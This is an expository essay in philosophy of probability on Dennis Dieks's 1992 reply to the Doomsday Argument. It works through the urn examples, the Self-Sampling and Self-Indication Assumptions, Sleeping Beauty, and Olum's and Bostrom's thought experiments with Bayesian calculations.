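# Dennis Dieks's 1992 Reply to the Doomsday Argument

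## The Doomsday Argument and the assumptions behind it

In 1992 the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks published "Doomsday—or: The Dangers of Statistics" in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. The paper replies to the Doomsday Argument, which the philosopher John Leslie had published three years earlier. According to that argument, our early position among all humans should make us think that humanity will end sooner than the known dangers alone would suggest. Dieks's best-known idea is that a person's own existence is evidence that the total number of people who ever live is large, and that this offsets the evidence Leslie drew from our early place in history.

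Philosophers still cite the paper for that idea. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, uses "Dieks's reply" to refer to a line of answers by Dieks and later writers. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) defends the principle behind the reply as the only way out of the Doomsday Argument. The dispute has also reached astrobiology, where Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, work through the argument again before asking how common life is in the universe.

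The astrophysicist Brandon Carter originated the argument. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalls presenting it some forty years earlier at a meeting in Cambridge, but not publishing it. He started from the postulate that you have an equal prior probability of finding yourself in the situation of any comparable human being. This favours scenarios with about as many people in the future as in the past over scenarios with vastly more future people. Leslie heard rumours of the argument from the physicist Frank Tipler. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, credits Leslie with the first clear statement in print, in 1989. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently published a version that uses elapsed time to predict, with 95% confidence, that a thing will continue for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as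 it has already lasted.

### From urns to people

Leslie's presentation relies on urns, and according to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* he devised it "only from rumours" about how Carter's own reasoning went. Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) gives the version that most later writers know. You have two urns in front of you, one with ten balls and the other with a million. The balls in each are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. You don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7.

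Before the draw, the left urn was as likely to hold ten balls as a million, so each hypothesis had a prior probability, its probability before the evidence is considered, of 50%. The chance of drawing number 7 is one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, you multiply each prior by the chance of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescale the products to add up to one. The products here are 0.05 and 0.0000005. After rescaling, the ten-ball hypothesis has a posterior probability, its probability given the evidence, of about 99.999%.

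Bostrom argues that drawing ball number 7 favors the small urn because that number is a hundred thousand times more probable from the small urn than from the million-ball urn. His argument relies on this ratio, not on the improbability of number 7 by itself, so it answers the objection that every particular ball was unlikely and drawing an unlikely one proves nothing. Ball number 5,000, by contrast, would have ruled out the small urn. If some draws would raise the probability of the million-ball urn, the others must lower it, because your probability before the draw must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have afterwards.

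In the Doomsday Argument, people take the place of the balls, and their birth ranks take the place of the numbers. A person's birth rank is their place in the order of all human births, about 60 billion for people alive today. Leslie (1996) noted in *The end is nigh* that, because of the population explosion, roughly one in ten of all humans so far are alive now. If the race died out soon, we would therefore have lived at a fairly ordinary point in its history. If it colonised the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one human in ten million would have lived when we do. Leslie thought we should be reluctant to believe ourselves so exceptional when a less flattering hypothesis is available.

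This talk of ordinary and exceptional positions is less precise than the urn examples. In *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a review of Leslie's book on human extinction, Greenberg (1999) imagines drawing names from an urn that holds either 20 or 40. If your name comes out twentieth, 20 names becomes more probable than it was before, even though twentieth is in the middle of 40. Only the comparison of likelihoods matters, so the argument is best judged in those terms.

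### The calculation

The example used throughout the literature comes from Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. It allows only two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, which Dieks (2001), in *The Probability of Doom*, calls Doom Soon (200 billion) and Doom Late (200 trillion). Suppose you have weighed asteroids, nuclear war and the other known threats, and you give Doom Soon a prior probability of 5%. You then take account of your birth rank.

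| | Doom Soon | Doom Late |
|---|---|---|
| Humans who will ever live | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
| Prior probability | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Chance of having birth rank 60 billion | 1 in 200 billion (5 × 10⁻¹²) | 1 in 200 trillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁵) |
| Prior × chance | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0475 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Posterior probability | 0.981 | 0.019 |

The last row comes from dividing each product by the sum of both:

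P(Doom Soon | birth rank) = 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.0475) ≈ 0.98

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Your prior odds on Doom Soon were 1 to 19. Your birth rank is a thousand times more probable if Doom Soon is true, so the odds become 1,000 to 19, which is again a probability of about 98%.

A rank of 3 or of 150 billion would give the same posterior as a rank of 60 billion, because the exact rank does not matter as long as it is possible on both hypotheses. One could equally take the evidence to be only that one is among the first 200 billion humans. This is certain on Doom Soon and has a chance of one in a thousand on Doom Late.

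The argument therefore shifts the probability of Doom Soon, and the result depends on the prior. With a prior of one in a thousand, the same evidence gives a probability of about 50%, and with a prior of one in a million, it gives only about 0.1%. Leslie's own estimate moved much less than the example might suggest. He first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, and raised it to 40% after considering the argument.

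The calculation counts births, so it also does not supply a date. Under Doom Soon, another 140 billion people could still be born. If the population settled at 12 billion with lifespans of 80 years, those births would take more than nine centuries, and with a much smaller population they could take far longer. Carter makes the same point about his own version, which leaves open whether a large population will last a few generations or a small one will last a very long time.

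Considering only two hypotheses is a simplification that affects the result. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, starts from equal priors for every possible total up to an enormous limit. After you learn your birth rank, the probability of each total is inversely proportional to its size. A total of exactly 100 billion is then a thousand times more probable than one of 100 trillion, but there are so many more large totals than small ones that together they can still hold most of the probability. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, tried priors that fall off as a power of the total, 1/Nˢ. The argument changed the expected end from distant to near only when s was between 1 and 2. With steeper priors, the end already looked near before the argument was applied, and with flatter ones it still looked distant afterwards.

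The result also depends on what the uncertainty is about. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* holds that Carter's published reasoning compares theories, whereas the urn version compares outcomes. If you have no idea what share of human-like species die out early, and you spread your belief evenly over every share from none to all, you start with a 50% probability of early extinction, as in an urn case with even odds. A low birth rank then supports theories on which early extinction is common, which raises the probability to about 86%. The plain two-hypothesis calculation would raise it to 99.9%. The probability of early extinction still rises under all these refinements, but the 98% figure is specific to the example.

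### The Self-Sampling Assumption and the reference class

Most of the table is ordinary risk assessment or arithmetic, but one row needs a further premise. That row gives the chance of having your birth rank as one divided by the number of people who will ever live. The random draw justifies this step in the case of the balls, but nobody drew you from the human race. Bostrom named the missing premise the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which says that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist at some time. An observer here is a being that can reason about its own place in the world.

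Greenberg objects here that we have no procedure that gives past, present and future humans an equal chance of selection, and that people who merely happen to be at hand, ourselves included, make poor random samples. Bostrom defends SSA as a rule for assigning degrees of belief, not a claim about how anyone came to exist. He imagines a hundred prisoners in separate cells, ninety of which are blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of the cell should be 90% confident that it is blue, whether a lottery or the laws of physics put the prisoner there.

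That case is easy to accept, but it falls short of what Leslie needs. The number of prisoners is fixed and the prisoner does not know which cell is theirs, whereas the total number of humans is in question and we know roughly when we live. A second thought experiment, the Incubator, is meant to address these differences. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates ninety-nine more people, in cells 2 to 100. You wake in a cell, knowing all this, and then discover that it is cell 1. You were certain to be there if the coin landed tails, but by SSA the chance was only one in a hundred if it landed heads. If you gave heads 50% before seeing the number, you should now give it 1/101, or just under 1%. SSA still applies here after you have learned your position, and it favours the smaller population.

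It is harder to settle whether the real human case is like the Incubator. The Incubator's occupant can imagine not yet having seen the number on the cell. Bostrom concedes in his book that a defender of the Doomsday Argument would need a comparable situation for us, in which a person has all the relevant evidence about the risks to humanity but no indication of their birth rank. He could not find one that clearly worked, and he left the point as a loose end to which a sceptic "may gladly cling".

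SSA also needs a reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn. The example assumes that this class contains all humans and nobody else. If it also included intelligent aliens, you would no longer know your rank within it. If it excluded everyone not yet born, your early position would be no surprise on either hypothesis and the shift would disappear, though *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* calls such a restriction "strangely parochial". Leslie thought that one may or may not count much-altered descendants as human, depending on whose survival one is asking about. But with a narrow class, a high probability of Doom Soon need not mean extinction. It could equally mean that our descendants will change until they no longer belong to the class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice does not affect substantive conclusions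 as long as the class is large enough for the question, but they leave the formal theory to later work.

### The Self-Indication Assumption

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the principle that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to the number of observers. The intuition is that you were more likely to exist in a larger population because there were more chances for you to be born.

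Bostrom coined the name "Self-Indication Assumption" (SIA) after Dieks's paper appeared. In 1996 he was still calling it the "Self-Indication axiom", and he listed it among the issues that anyone assessing the Doomsday Argument has to settle. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, credits Dieks with the first discussion of the idea and defends it, arguing that it exactly cancels the shift towards Doom Soon. In the worked example, someone who accepts SIA would apply it before taking the birth rank into account. They hold that the 5% and 95% probabilities, which reflect only the known dangers, leave out the evidence that you exist.

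Leslie's argument assumes that a person is certain to be included however few people there are. The urn example makes this assumption easy to overlook, because ball number 7 is certain to be in the left urn whether that urn holds ten balls or a million. Greenberg describes a draw without that guarantee. An urn holds either all the balls from 1 to 100 or just ten of them, which could be any ten, and you draw ball number 3. If every selection of ten was equally likely, ball 3 had a one in ten chance of being among the ten and, if it was, a one in ten chance of being drawn. Its overall chance was therefore one in a hundred, the same as in the full urn, so the draw gives no reason to think the urn holds only ten balls.

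## What Dieks argued, how Leslie replied, and what Dieks said later

Ball 3 might not have been in Greenberg's urn of ten. Dieks had already applied the same idea to people in 1992, arguing that any of us might never have existed. As Olum describes Dieks's principle, each of us is much more likely to exist if the human race is long-lived. Your existence therefore raises the probability of Doom Late, and your early birth rank lowers it again.

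### Two shifts that cancel

In 1996, Bostrom devised a thought experiment that illustrates both shifts. Experimenters put 303 volunteers to sleep in four tall buildings. Three buildings have a sleeper on each of their 100 floors, and the fourth has one on each of its lowest three floors. The experimenters choose a building at random and wake everyone in it, so they have a 75% chance of choosing a full building.

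Now you wake in a windowless room. Of the 303 people who might have woken, 300 are in full buildings, so you should be 99% confident that yours is full. Then you find a window and see you are on the second floor. All four buildings have someone on the second floor, and you are equally likely to be any of those four people, so your confidence returns to 75%. Someone who skipped the update to 99%, and treated themselves as a random sample from the building whose occupants woke, would end up only 8% confident that it is full.

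The sleepers stand for possible observers, people who would exist if a given hypothesis were true, and those who wake stand for the humans who actually live at some time. The comparison is imperfect because a sleeper exists whether or not anyone wakes them, while a person who would live only under Doom Late never exists if Doom Soon is true. Bostrom himself gave up the analogy later in the same paper. The experiment would take place on an Earth with billions of other people, whose existence affects the calculation.

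The cancellation is harder to dispute when everyone in the calculation exists. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) supposes that we know of a million civilisations with 200 billion people each and a million with 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of them, but we don't know which size it is. Suppose the known dangers imply a 5% probability that it is small, or odds of 1 to 19. Any one large civilisation contains a thousand times as many people as a small one, so your being human changes the odds to 1 to 19,000. Your early birth rank is a thousand times more probable in a small civilisation, so it changes the odds back to 1 to 19.

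Bostrom credits this result to Dieks's 1992 paper and says Dieks stated it more explicitly in 1999. It holds without SIA but requires knowledge of other civilisations that nobody has. If we merely suspect that aliens exist, and have no idea how many of their civilisations stay small, Bostrom thinks the Doomsday Argument still applies. An early birth rank would then suggest that small civilisations are more common than we had supposed.

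In 1996 Bostrom wrote that Dieks was the first to note that the evidence from existence and the evidence from birth rank cancel exactly, and that Kopf and colleagues showed this. He also thought that Dieks had not seriously tried to give independent reasons for the principle. In his later annotated *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, Bostrom still believes that Dieks was first, but he finds the original paper unclear and notes that it lacks the calculation showing the cancellation to be exact. The two accounts are compatible if Dieks had the idea and Kopf and colleagues supplied the proof two years later. Dieks should therefore get credit for the idea, but not for the formulas that later writers attach to his name.

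### The prior and the range of hypotheses

Dieks also raised a different objection in 1992, about how many possible population sizes one considers. Bostrom mentions it in a note and answers the version that Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver gave in 1998. They assign equal probability to every total number of humans up to some limit. The expected total then depends on the limit, so considering more hypotheses can push the predicted end of humanity as far into the future as one likes.

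Korb and Oliver's range runs from 1 billion to 2,048 billion humans in steps of a billion. Someone whose birth rank is 60 billion can rule out the smaller totals, and would expect about 1,050 billion humans in all before using the Doomsday Argument. The argument lowers that estimate to about 560 billion. If the range extends to 4,096 billion, the estimate falls from about 2,080 billion to about 950 billion. A wider range makes the end look more distant, as Korb and Oliver hold, but the argument still cuts the estimate roughly in half.

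Bostrom's main answer is that nobody is free to choose the range. If this method worked, anyone who feared nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis could have reassured themselves by thinking of larger possible populations. He thinks the prior has to come from an assessment of the threats to human survival, including a guess about those we haven't yet imagined, and that it should be the same prior a person who rejects the Doomsday Argument would use. He also doubts that equal probabilities are close to correct. He finds a total between 100 billion and 500 billion much more probable than one in an equally wide band starting at 10²⁰.

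Leslie is right that the shift survives, because any prior that allows more than one total number of humans will move towards the smaller totals. A prior that gives enough weight to large totals can keep doom distant, as the calculations by Schwarz and by Kopf and colleagues also showed, but it can't make the evidence neutral. Dieks later made a stronger point about the prior.

### Leslie's reply and Hanson's rock

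Leslie answered Dieks in the same issue of the *Philosophical Quarterly*, in a five-page paper called *Doomsday Revisited*. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) quotes a passage from it in an archived email, *Re: Doomsday Example*. Leslie wrote that Dieks would be "very obviously wrong" if he had said only that "more observers meant more opportunities of being an observer" rather than an unconscious collection of atoms. Leslie's reason was that such collections observe nothing, so we must leave them out when we calculate what observers should expect to observe.

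Leslie put this conditionally, and he may have been ruling out one reading of Dieks without attributing it to him. The reading still matters because, if your existence is evidence, there must be an alternative to your existing, and one candidate is that the matter in your body might have formed something else.

Hanson defended that alternative. He wrote that the universe does not know or care whether we exist, so a list of the ways it might have been should not give special treatment to atoms that form an observer. He said we can ask what would have happened to his atoms if humans had never evolved, and he was willing to express this as "I could have been a rock". He thought this was no stranger than the idea, common in discussions of the Doomsday Argument, that one could have been some other human.

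Bostrom replied the same day that Leslie's remark concerned what observers should expect to see, not what the universe should contain. If humans had never evolved, he argued, Hanson would not exist, and there would be no fact about which rock was him. Bostrom considered talk of having been someone else only shorthand for asking what Hanson should believe about his time and place if he forgot certain facts while remaining Hanson.

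Three days later, in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (1998), Hanson used the rock in a calculation. He describes four toy universes, each with four places and five times, which makes twenty slots. Every slot holds dead rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. Humans never evolve in the first universe, fill one slot in the second and three in the third, and share seven with posthumans in the fourth. You know that you are a human at time 3, which is possible in every universe but the first.

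If you reason as a random member of the human and posthuman population, the universe with a single human slot has a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/7), or about 68%, although Hanson gives 72%. He then supposes that you could have been in any slot and treats the eighty combinations of universe and slot as equally probable, which makes the probability of early extinction one third. He gets the same answer by the ordinary method of considering only which universe is real, without considering who you might have been.

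The rocks produce this result because they make the universes equal in size, with twenty slots each. The more humans and posthumans a universe contains, therefore, the greater your chance of being one of them. If you knew only that you were human or posthuman, the early-extinction universe would have a probability of 1/11. Learning that you are a human at time 3 raises that to 1/3. Hanson concedes that the method is hard to apply to universes with different numbers of slots or to infinite populations.

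Bostrom had already pointed out to him that he didn't need the rocks. Someone who counts only observers, as Leslie insists, can still accept SIA, since SIA compares the numbers of observers under different hypotheses. So Leslie's remark about unconscious atoms doesn't refute the idea that existence is evidence. For that, Leslie also needed to claim that people who never exist don't count either, and he argued for this in his 1996 book.

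### Forgetting the date

Dieks takes a different approach in his later papers. In *The Probability of Doom* (2001), he accepts Leslie's mathematics but calls the argument "formally valid, but ineffective". The calculation relates prior probabilities to posterior ones but doesn't determine the value of either. Monton also takes from that paper the point that Doom Soon and Doom Late should imply the same present population figures, because otherwise a census could in principle refute one of them. The hypotheses differ only about the distant future, so ordinary facts about the present can't favour either.

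Bostrom interprets the 2001 paper to mean that one can adjust the prior until the posterior has its ordinary value. That would be a weak reply if nothing else justified the adjustment. In 1996 Bostrom had criticised Leslie for a similar move involving the reference class, arguing that numbers chosen to produce a desired answer are not really priors.

Dieks gave a justification in *Reasoning About the Future*, a 2005 preprint that he published in *Synthese* in 2007. He argues that our ordinary judgements already take our place in history into account. We can use scientific probabilities as predictions only because we know that we live before the events in question. Suppose astronomers give an asteroid a 5% chance of wiping out humanity in 2100. People can use this figure as a forecast if they know that 2100 is still to come. Someone who has lost all track of the date can't, because they may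 be living long after 2100, in which case the asteroid missed.

On this view, the 5% in the standard example is already a posterior probability, held by someone who knows the date. We can use Bayes's rule to work out what that person should believe after forgetting it. An early date is a thousand times more probable under Doom Soon than under Doom Late, so if the odds of Doom Soon are 1 to 19 with the date, they must be 1 to 19,000 without it. Forgetting the date should therefore cut the probability of Doom Soon from 5% to about 1 in 19,000, and learning it again should restore the 5%.

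Hanson had made a similar argument in 1998, with a touring musician who wakes up hung over in a hotel room and can't remember who he is. Only a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but those who do spend three times as long in hotel rooms. They therefore account for half of musicians' hotel nights, so he should put his chances of a lasting career at 50%. Hanson concludes that amnesia should make a person more optimistic about both a career and humanity.

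Leslie and Dieks can agree that taking the date into account multiplies the odds on Doom Soon by a thousand, but they disagree about whether 5% is the probability before or after that step. Defenders of the Doomsday Argument also ask us to imagine having amnesia about when we live. We have in fact always known this, and Bostrom explained in 1996 why defenders think that is harmless. They think it matters only whether we have taken the knowledge fully into account, and that nobody would have noticed its implications without hearing the argument.

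Dieks is more convincing in this exchange. People who estimate the risk from asteroids or nuclear war know the date and intend their estimates as forecasts from that date. To show that they have neglected it, one would need a reason to think that 5% is the right estimate for someone who doesn't know the date. The Doomsday Argument doesn't provide one, because the prior is one of its assumptions.

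### Sleeping Beauty

Dieks supports his analysis with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. Philosophers called halfers think she should then give heads a probability of 1/2, while those called thirders say 1/3.

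The comparison with doom depends on how her probability for heads changes when she is told that it is Monday. A halfer typically gives 1/2 to Monday with heads, 1/4 to Monday with tails, and 1/4 to Tuesday with tails. Ruling out Tuesday leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so heads rises to 2/3. A thirder gives each of the three possibilities 1/3, so heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Heads corresponds to Doom Soon because it is the outcome with fewer positions one might occupy.

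| | Before learning the date | After learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer's probability of heads | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder's probability of heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Doom Soon, by Leslie's reasoning | 5% | 98% |
| Doom Soon, by Dieks's reasoning | 1 in 19,000 | 5% |

Dieks concludes that thirders should find the Doomsday Argument ineffective and that halfers should agree that doom is imminent. He adds that the halfers are wrong. The experimenters wake Beauty on Monday in any case, so they could wait until that evening to toss the coin. A halfer who knows it is Monday would then give heads a probability of 2/3, even though the coin is fair and has not been tossed yet. Dieks finds the same mistake in the Doomsday Argument, where a person's position in time overrides a good estimate of the chance of a future event.

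Some halfers try to avoid the dilemma. *Sleeping Beauty Problem, Anthropic Principle and Perspective Reasoning*, an online forum post, mentions the view that the probability of heads should stay at 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Halfers who hold this view could reject both the thirders' answer and the Doomsday Argument. But they would have to stop using Bayes's rule in the ordinary way for evidence about the date, and according to the post, every rule that philosophers have proposed in its place has serious drawbacks. Dieks's dilemma therefore still holds for halfers who revise their beliefs in the usual way.

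### Whether Dieks relies on the Self-Indication Assumption

Dieks says that the shift that occurs when someone forgets the date can be derived without assuming SIA. In comments on the 2001 paper, Bostrom calls him a "closet supporter of SIA" and expects him to deny it vigorously.

For the human future, the two positions give the same probabilities throughout. A person who accepts SIA starts with 5%, based on the known dangers, moves to 1 in 19,000 after taking their own existence as evidence, and returns to 5% on learning their birth rank. Dieks's forgetful person starts at 1 in 19,000 and then moves to 5%. Bostrom is right to that extent, because anyone who follows Dieks here will have the same beliefs as someone who accepts SIA.

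Their reasons differ, because a supporter of SIA treats a person's existence as evidence, while Dieks works backward from a forecast that the person makes at a known date. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty exists and wakes up whichever way the coin lands, so her existence can't be evidence about the coin. Thirders still lower the probability of heads when she doesn't know the day. To cover her case, a supporter of SIA has to count awakenings instead of people.

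Dieks's answer can differ from SIA's when time plays no part. In one variant of the Incubator, set in an otherwise empty universe, the machine creates ten people at the same moment if its coin lands heads and one person if it lands tails. Under SIA, you should favour heads by ten to one. Leslie's answer is fifty-fifty. Dieks's reasoning about dates gives no answer, since the toss is over and no knowledge of the date would place you before it. He could therefore agree with Leslie here without taking back anything he said about doom.

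But suppose that the machine numbers the people it creates, and you learn that you are number 1. As in the original Incubator, Leslie's reasoning then favours the smaller population and raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 10/11. If Dieks agreed with Leslie, he would have to accept this reasoning for a coin that has already landed and reject it for one that has yet to be tossed. A supporter of SIA avoids this difficulty, ending at fifty-fifty in both cases.

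## Olum's defence: counting possible people like actual ones

In his later papers, Dieks tried to answer Leslie without assuming SIA, whereas Olum, a cosmologist at Tufts University, argues for the assumption directly. He counts people who might have existed the same way as people who do, so if a hypothesis implies a thousand times as many people, you have a thousand times as many ways to exist under it. The disagreement is over whether merely possible people belong in the calculation, not over the algebra that follows.

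### The cancellation

Take any hypothesis h about how many people will ever live. Call its prior probability, based on the known dangers, P(h), and the number of people it implies N(h). SIA multiplies the prior by N(h). SSA then multiplies the result by the chance of having your birth rank, which is 1/N(h) for any rank the hypothesis allows:

P(h) × N(h) × 1/N(h) = P(h)

The number of people cancels out. In the standard example, the odds on Doom Late rise a thousandfold and then fall by the same factor.

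| | Doom Soon | Doom Late | Odds on Doom Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 to 1 |
| Multiplied by the number of people | 10 billion | 190 trillion | 19,000 to 1 |
| Multiplied by the chance of your birth rank | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 to 1 |

Kopf and colleagues gave the first exact proof in 1994, for any number of hypotheses. They separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse. P₀(N) is the probability that human history contains N people, whether or not you are one of them. P(N) is the probability that the history you live in contains N people. If your chance of being in a history is proportional to its population, P(N) equals N × P₀(N), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking your birth rank into account divides this by N, which cancels the earlier factor of N and leaves P₀(N). Your rank then rules out any total smaller than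 itself and has no other effect.

The constant is the average population over all possible histories, so the proof works only if that average is finite. A prior that falls off only as 1/N² gives an infinite average unless N has an upper limit.

Kopf and colleagues prefer to start from P₀(N) because a theory of how human history might go would supply it directly. They concede that someone who starts from P(N), as Leslie does, must still correct for birth rank. They therefore claim that their approach makes the Doomsday Argument unnecessary, but not that it proves the argument wrong.

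Their illustration uses two roads, one much longer than the other. Say the short road has ten houses and the long one a thousand. A house chosen at random from all 1,010 is almost certainly on the long road. If it turns out to be the third from the north end, the two roads become equally probable, since each has one house in that position. But suppose you toss a coin to choose a road and then pick a house at random on it. If you get the third house, the odds are 100 to 1 that you are on the short road. The proof applies to us only if being born is more like choosing from all the houses at once than choosing a road first.

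Leslie had already denied that coming into existence is like an ordinary lottery, in which we would have existed whether or not we had tickets. He wrote that "it seems wrong to treat ourselves as if we were once immaterial souls" hoping for bodies. Kopf and colleagues quote the passage and leave the choice between the two priors for another occasion.

Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock found the cancellation independently in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). They accept part of Leslie's argument: given that we exist, our existing now favours an earlier doom. But the fact that we exist at all favours a later one, and in simple cases the two effects cancel. Nobody discovers that they exist, so it is unclear how that fact could change anyone's probabilities. Bartha and Hitchcock address this difficulty, known as the problem of old evidence, by reasoning as though the fact were not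 yet known. Bostrom, in his annotated *Preprint archive*, calls this the "disembodied souls approach", the same complaint that Leslie made.

### God's coin toss

Souls are unnecessary when all the groups exist. With the million small and million large civilisations, for example, the two shifts cancel under SSA alone. In *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999), Bostrom generalised from this case to the no-outsider requirement, under which anyone using SSA must include every observer who belongs in the reference class. Leslie rejected the requirement, but he agreed with Olum and Bostrom about a simpler case. If God creates one set of ten people and another of a thousand, you should think it much more probable that you are in the larger set, until you learn that your position exists in both.

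In the thought experiment called God's coin toss, only one of the sets of people exists. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you find that your room number is between 1 and 10.

Olum attributes to Leslie and Bostrom the same reasoning as in the Incubator, on which you should give heads 1/2 before you see your room number and about 99% after seeing a low one, because a low number is a hundred times more probable on heads. Olum instead starts from the 1,010 people who might be in your position. A thousand of them would be right to believe in tails, so he gives heads about 1% at first. A low room number then raises it to 1/2, since there are ten ways to be in a low-numbered room on either outcome.

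To find out which is right, Olum describes two experiments on which he expects everyone to agree. Both draw on a large pool of people in separate waiting rooms. In the random protocol, the experimenter tosses a coin, then picks ten subjects at random for heads or a thousand for tails. In the guaranteed protocol, she makes sure you are one of the subjects whether the coin lands heads or tails, and assigns you a room at random.

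| | Probability of heads once the experiment begins | After you see a room number from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | about 1% | 50% |
| Guaranteed selection | 50% | about 99% |

Under random selection, being chosen is evidence for tails, because the experimenter was a hundred times more likely to choose you if the coin landed tails. Under the guarantee, being chosen isn't evidence either way. Olum's answer to God's coin toss matches the first row and Leslie's matches the second. The comparison doesn't settle the matter by itself, because the subjects whom the experimenter passes over still exist, unlike the people whom God doesn't create.

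### Who could have a guarantee

Olum prefers random selection mainly because not everyone can be guaranteed to exist. Only ten people are created if the coin lands heads, so at most ten can be certain of being created however it lands. If it lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand people had no such guarantee and should reason differently from those who did. Yet in God's coin toss, all thousand have the same evidence until they see their numbers. Your existence doesn't show that you were guaranteed to exist, just as a subject's selection in the random protocol doesn't show that the experimenter had to choose her. To claim the guarantee, you would need to believe that God was bound to create you in particular.

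This is a good argument against the guarantee, but Leslie's answer doesn't need it. Under SSA, each of the thousand people should reason as a random member of whichever group exists. They can all follow that rule, and all will assign heads a probability of 1/2 before seeing their numbers.

In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom defends the restriction to actual people. He argues that only people who exist can regard themselves as a sample of anything, so it is no coincidence that the sample is an actual person. SIA would be correct if a messenger had picked a possible observer at random, checked whether that observer existed, and reported the answer. But the messenger might have reported that the observer didn't exist, whereas you could never have learned that you don't exist.

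His own four-buildings experiment shows why that last step doesn't follow. Sleepers left unconscious never learn that nobody woke them, but those who wake still have good evidence that their building is full. Evidence can favour a hypothesis even if nobody could have observed the alternative. Bostrom must therefore rely on the other difference between the cases, which is that the sleepers exist and uncreated people do not. Olum denies that this difference matters, and the asymmetry of the guarantee doesn't show that he is right.

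### When the small group shrinks to nothing

Now suppose that tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number, N, which you know. If N is zero, you can be certain that the coin landed tails, because otherwise you wouldn't exist. On Olum's view, the probability of heads before you see a room number is N/(N + 10 billion). It falls smoothly towards zero as N falls, and is about one in ten billion when N is 1. On Leslie's view, it stays at 1/2 for every N down to 1 and then drops to zero when N is zero, a jump that Olum finds strange.

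Leslie's explanation is reasonable. He argues that you learn from existing only that somebody exists, which is equally true in a world with one person and a world with ten billion, and false only in an empty world. Bostrom likewise accepts that your existence counts against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers, but only against those.

The jump also disappears if one varies the probability that a person exists instead of the number of people. Suppose heads produces one person with probability p and nobody otherwise, while tails still produces ten billion. Leslie's reasoning then gives heads a probability of p/(1 + p), which falls smoothly from 1/2 to zero as p falls from 1 to zero. The jump in Olum's example arises because people come in whole numbers, so it doesn't count for much against Leslie.

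### One toss or many

Leslie's position is harder to defend when the coin is tossed repeatedly. If God tosses it a thousand times, there will be about 500 groups of ten and 500 groups of a thousand. Roughly 5,000 people in low-numbered rooms will exist because of heads and roughly 5,000 because of tails. Leslie agrees that a person in such a room should then regard the two outcomes as about equally probable, and he holds to 99% only if God tosses once.

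Bostrom explained in 1996 why this restriction isn't arbitrary. After many tosses, the large and small groups all contain actual people, so you can ask which kind you are in, but after one toss there is only one group and nothing to compare it with. Leslie accordingly said that the four-buildings experiment resembles our own situation only if the experimenters run it once.

If people in low-numbered rooms reason by SSA, the probability that their own group came from heads falls gradually as tosses are added, from 99% with one toss to about 97% with two and about 58% with ten. Each additional toss is independent of the one that produced their group, but it raises the chance that small and large groups both exist.

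Olum objects that this separates probability from sensible betting. Suppose everyone in rooms 1 to 10 stakes $10 to win $1 on heads, which looks like an excellent bet if heads is 99% probable. If the coin lands heads, the ten people gain $10 in total, and if it lands tails, they lose $100. The policy loses them $45 per toss on average, and repeating the experiment only makes the loss more certain. Leslie accepted this and wrote that in such cases we must reject the intuition that probabilities should match the bets that would pay best over endless repetitions. A defender can say that someone living in the only group there will ever be has no reason to care about an average over groups that never exist. But the person placing the bet doesn't know which group that is, and the fact that the coin will be tossed only once isn't enough to justify a rule that loses money on average.

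Bostrom came to think that the important factor was how many people exist regardless of the outcome, not how many tosses there are. He imagined a universe that already contains a thousand people when a single coin toss adds either one more or ten more. If you learn that you are one of the people added, the larger number becomes about ten times as probable as the smaller, because the added people make up about 1% of the population in one case and 0.1% in the other.

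### Observers too far away to affect us

Without SIA, therefore, the probability we should assign to human extinction depends on what else lives in the universe. The Doomsday Argument applies in full if we are alone, but it has no effect if we know that there are many small and many large civilisations, even if all of them are too far away ever to send us a signal. Olum finds it very strange that places with no causal connection to us could bear on our future.

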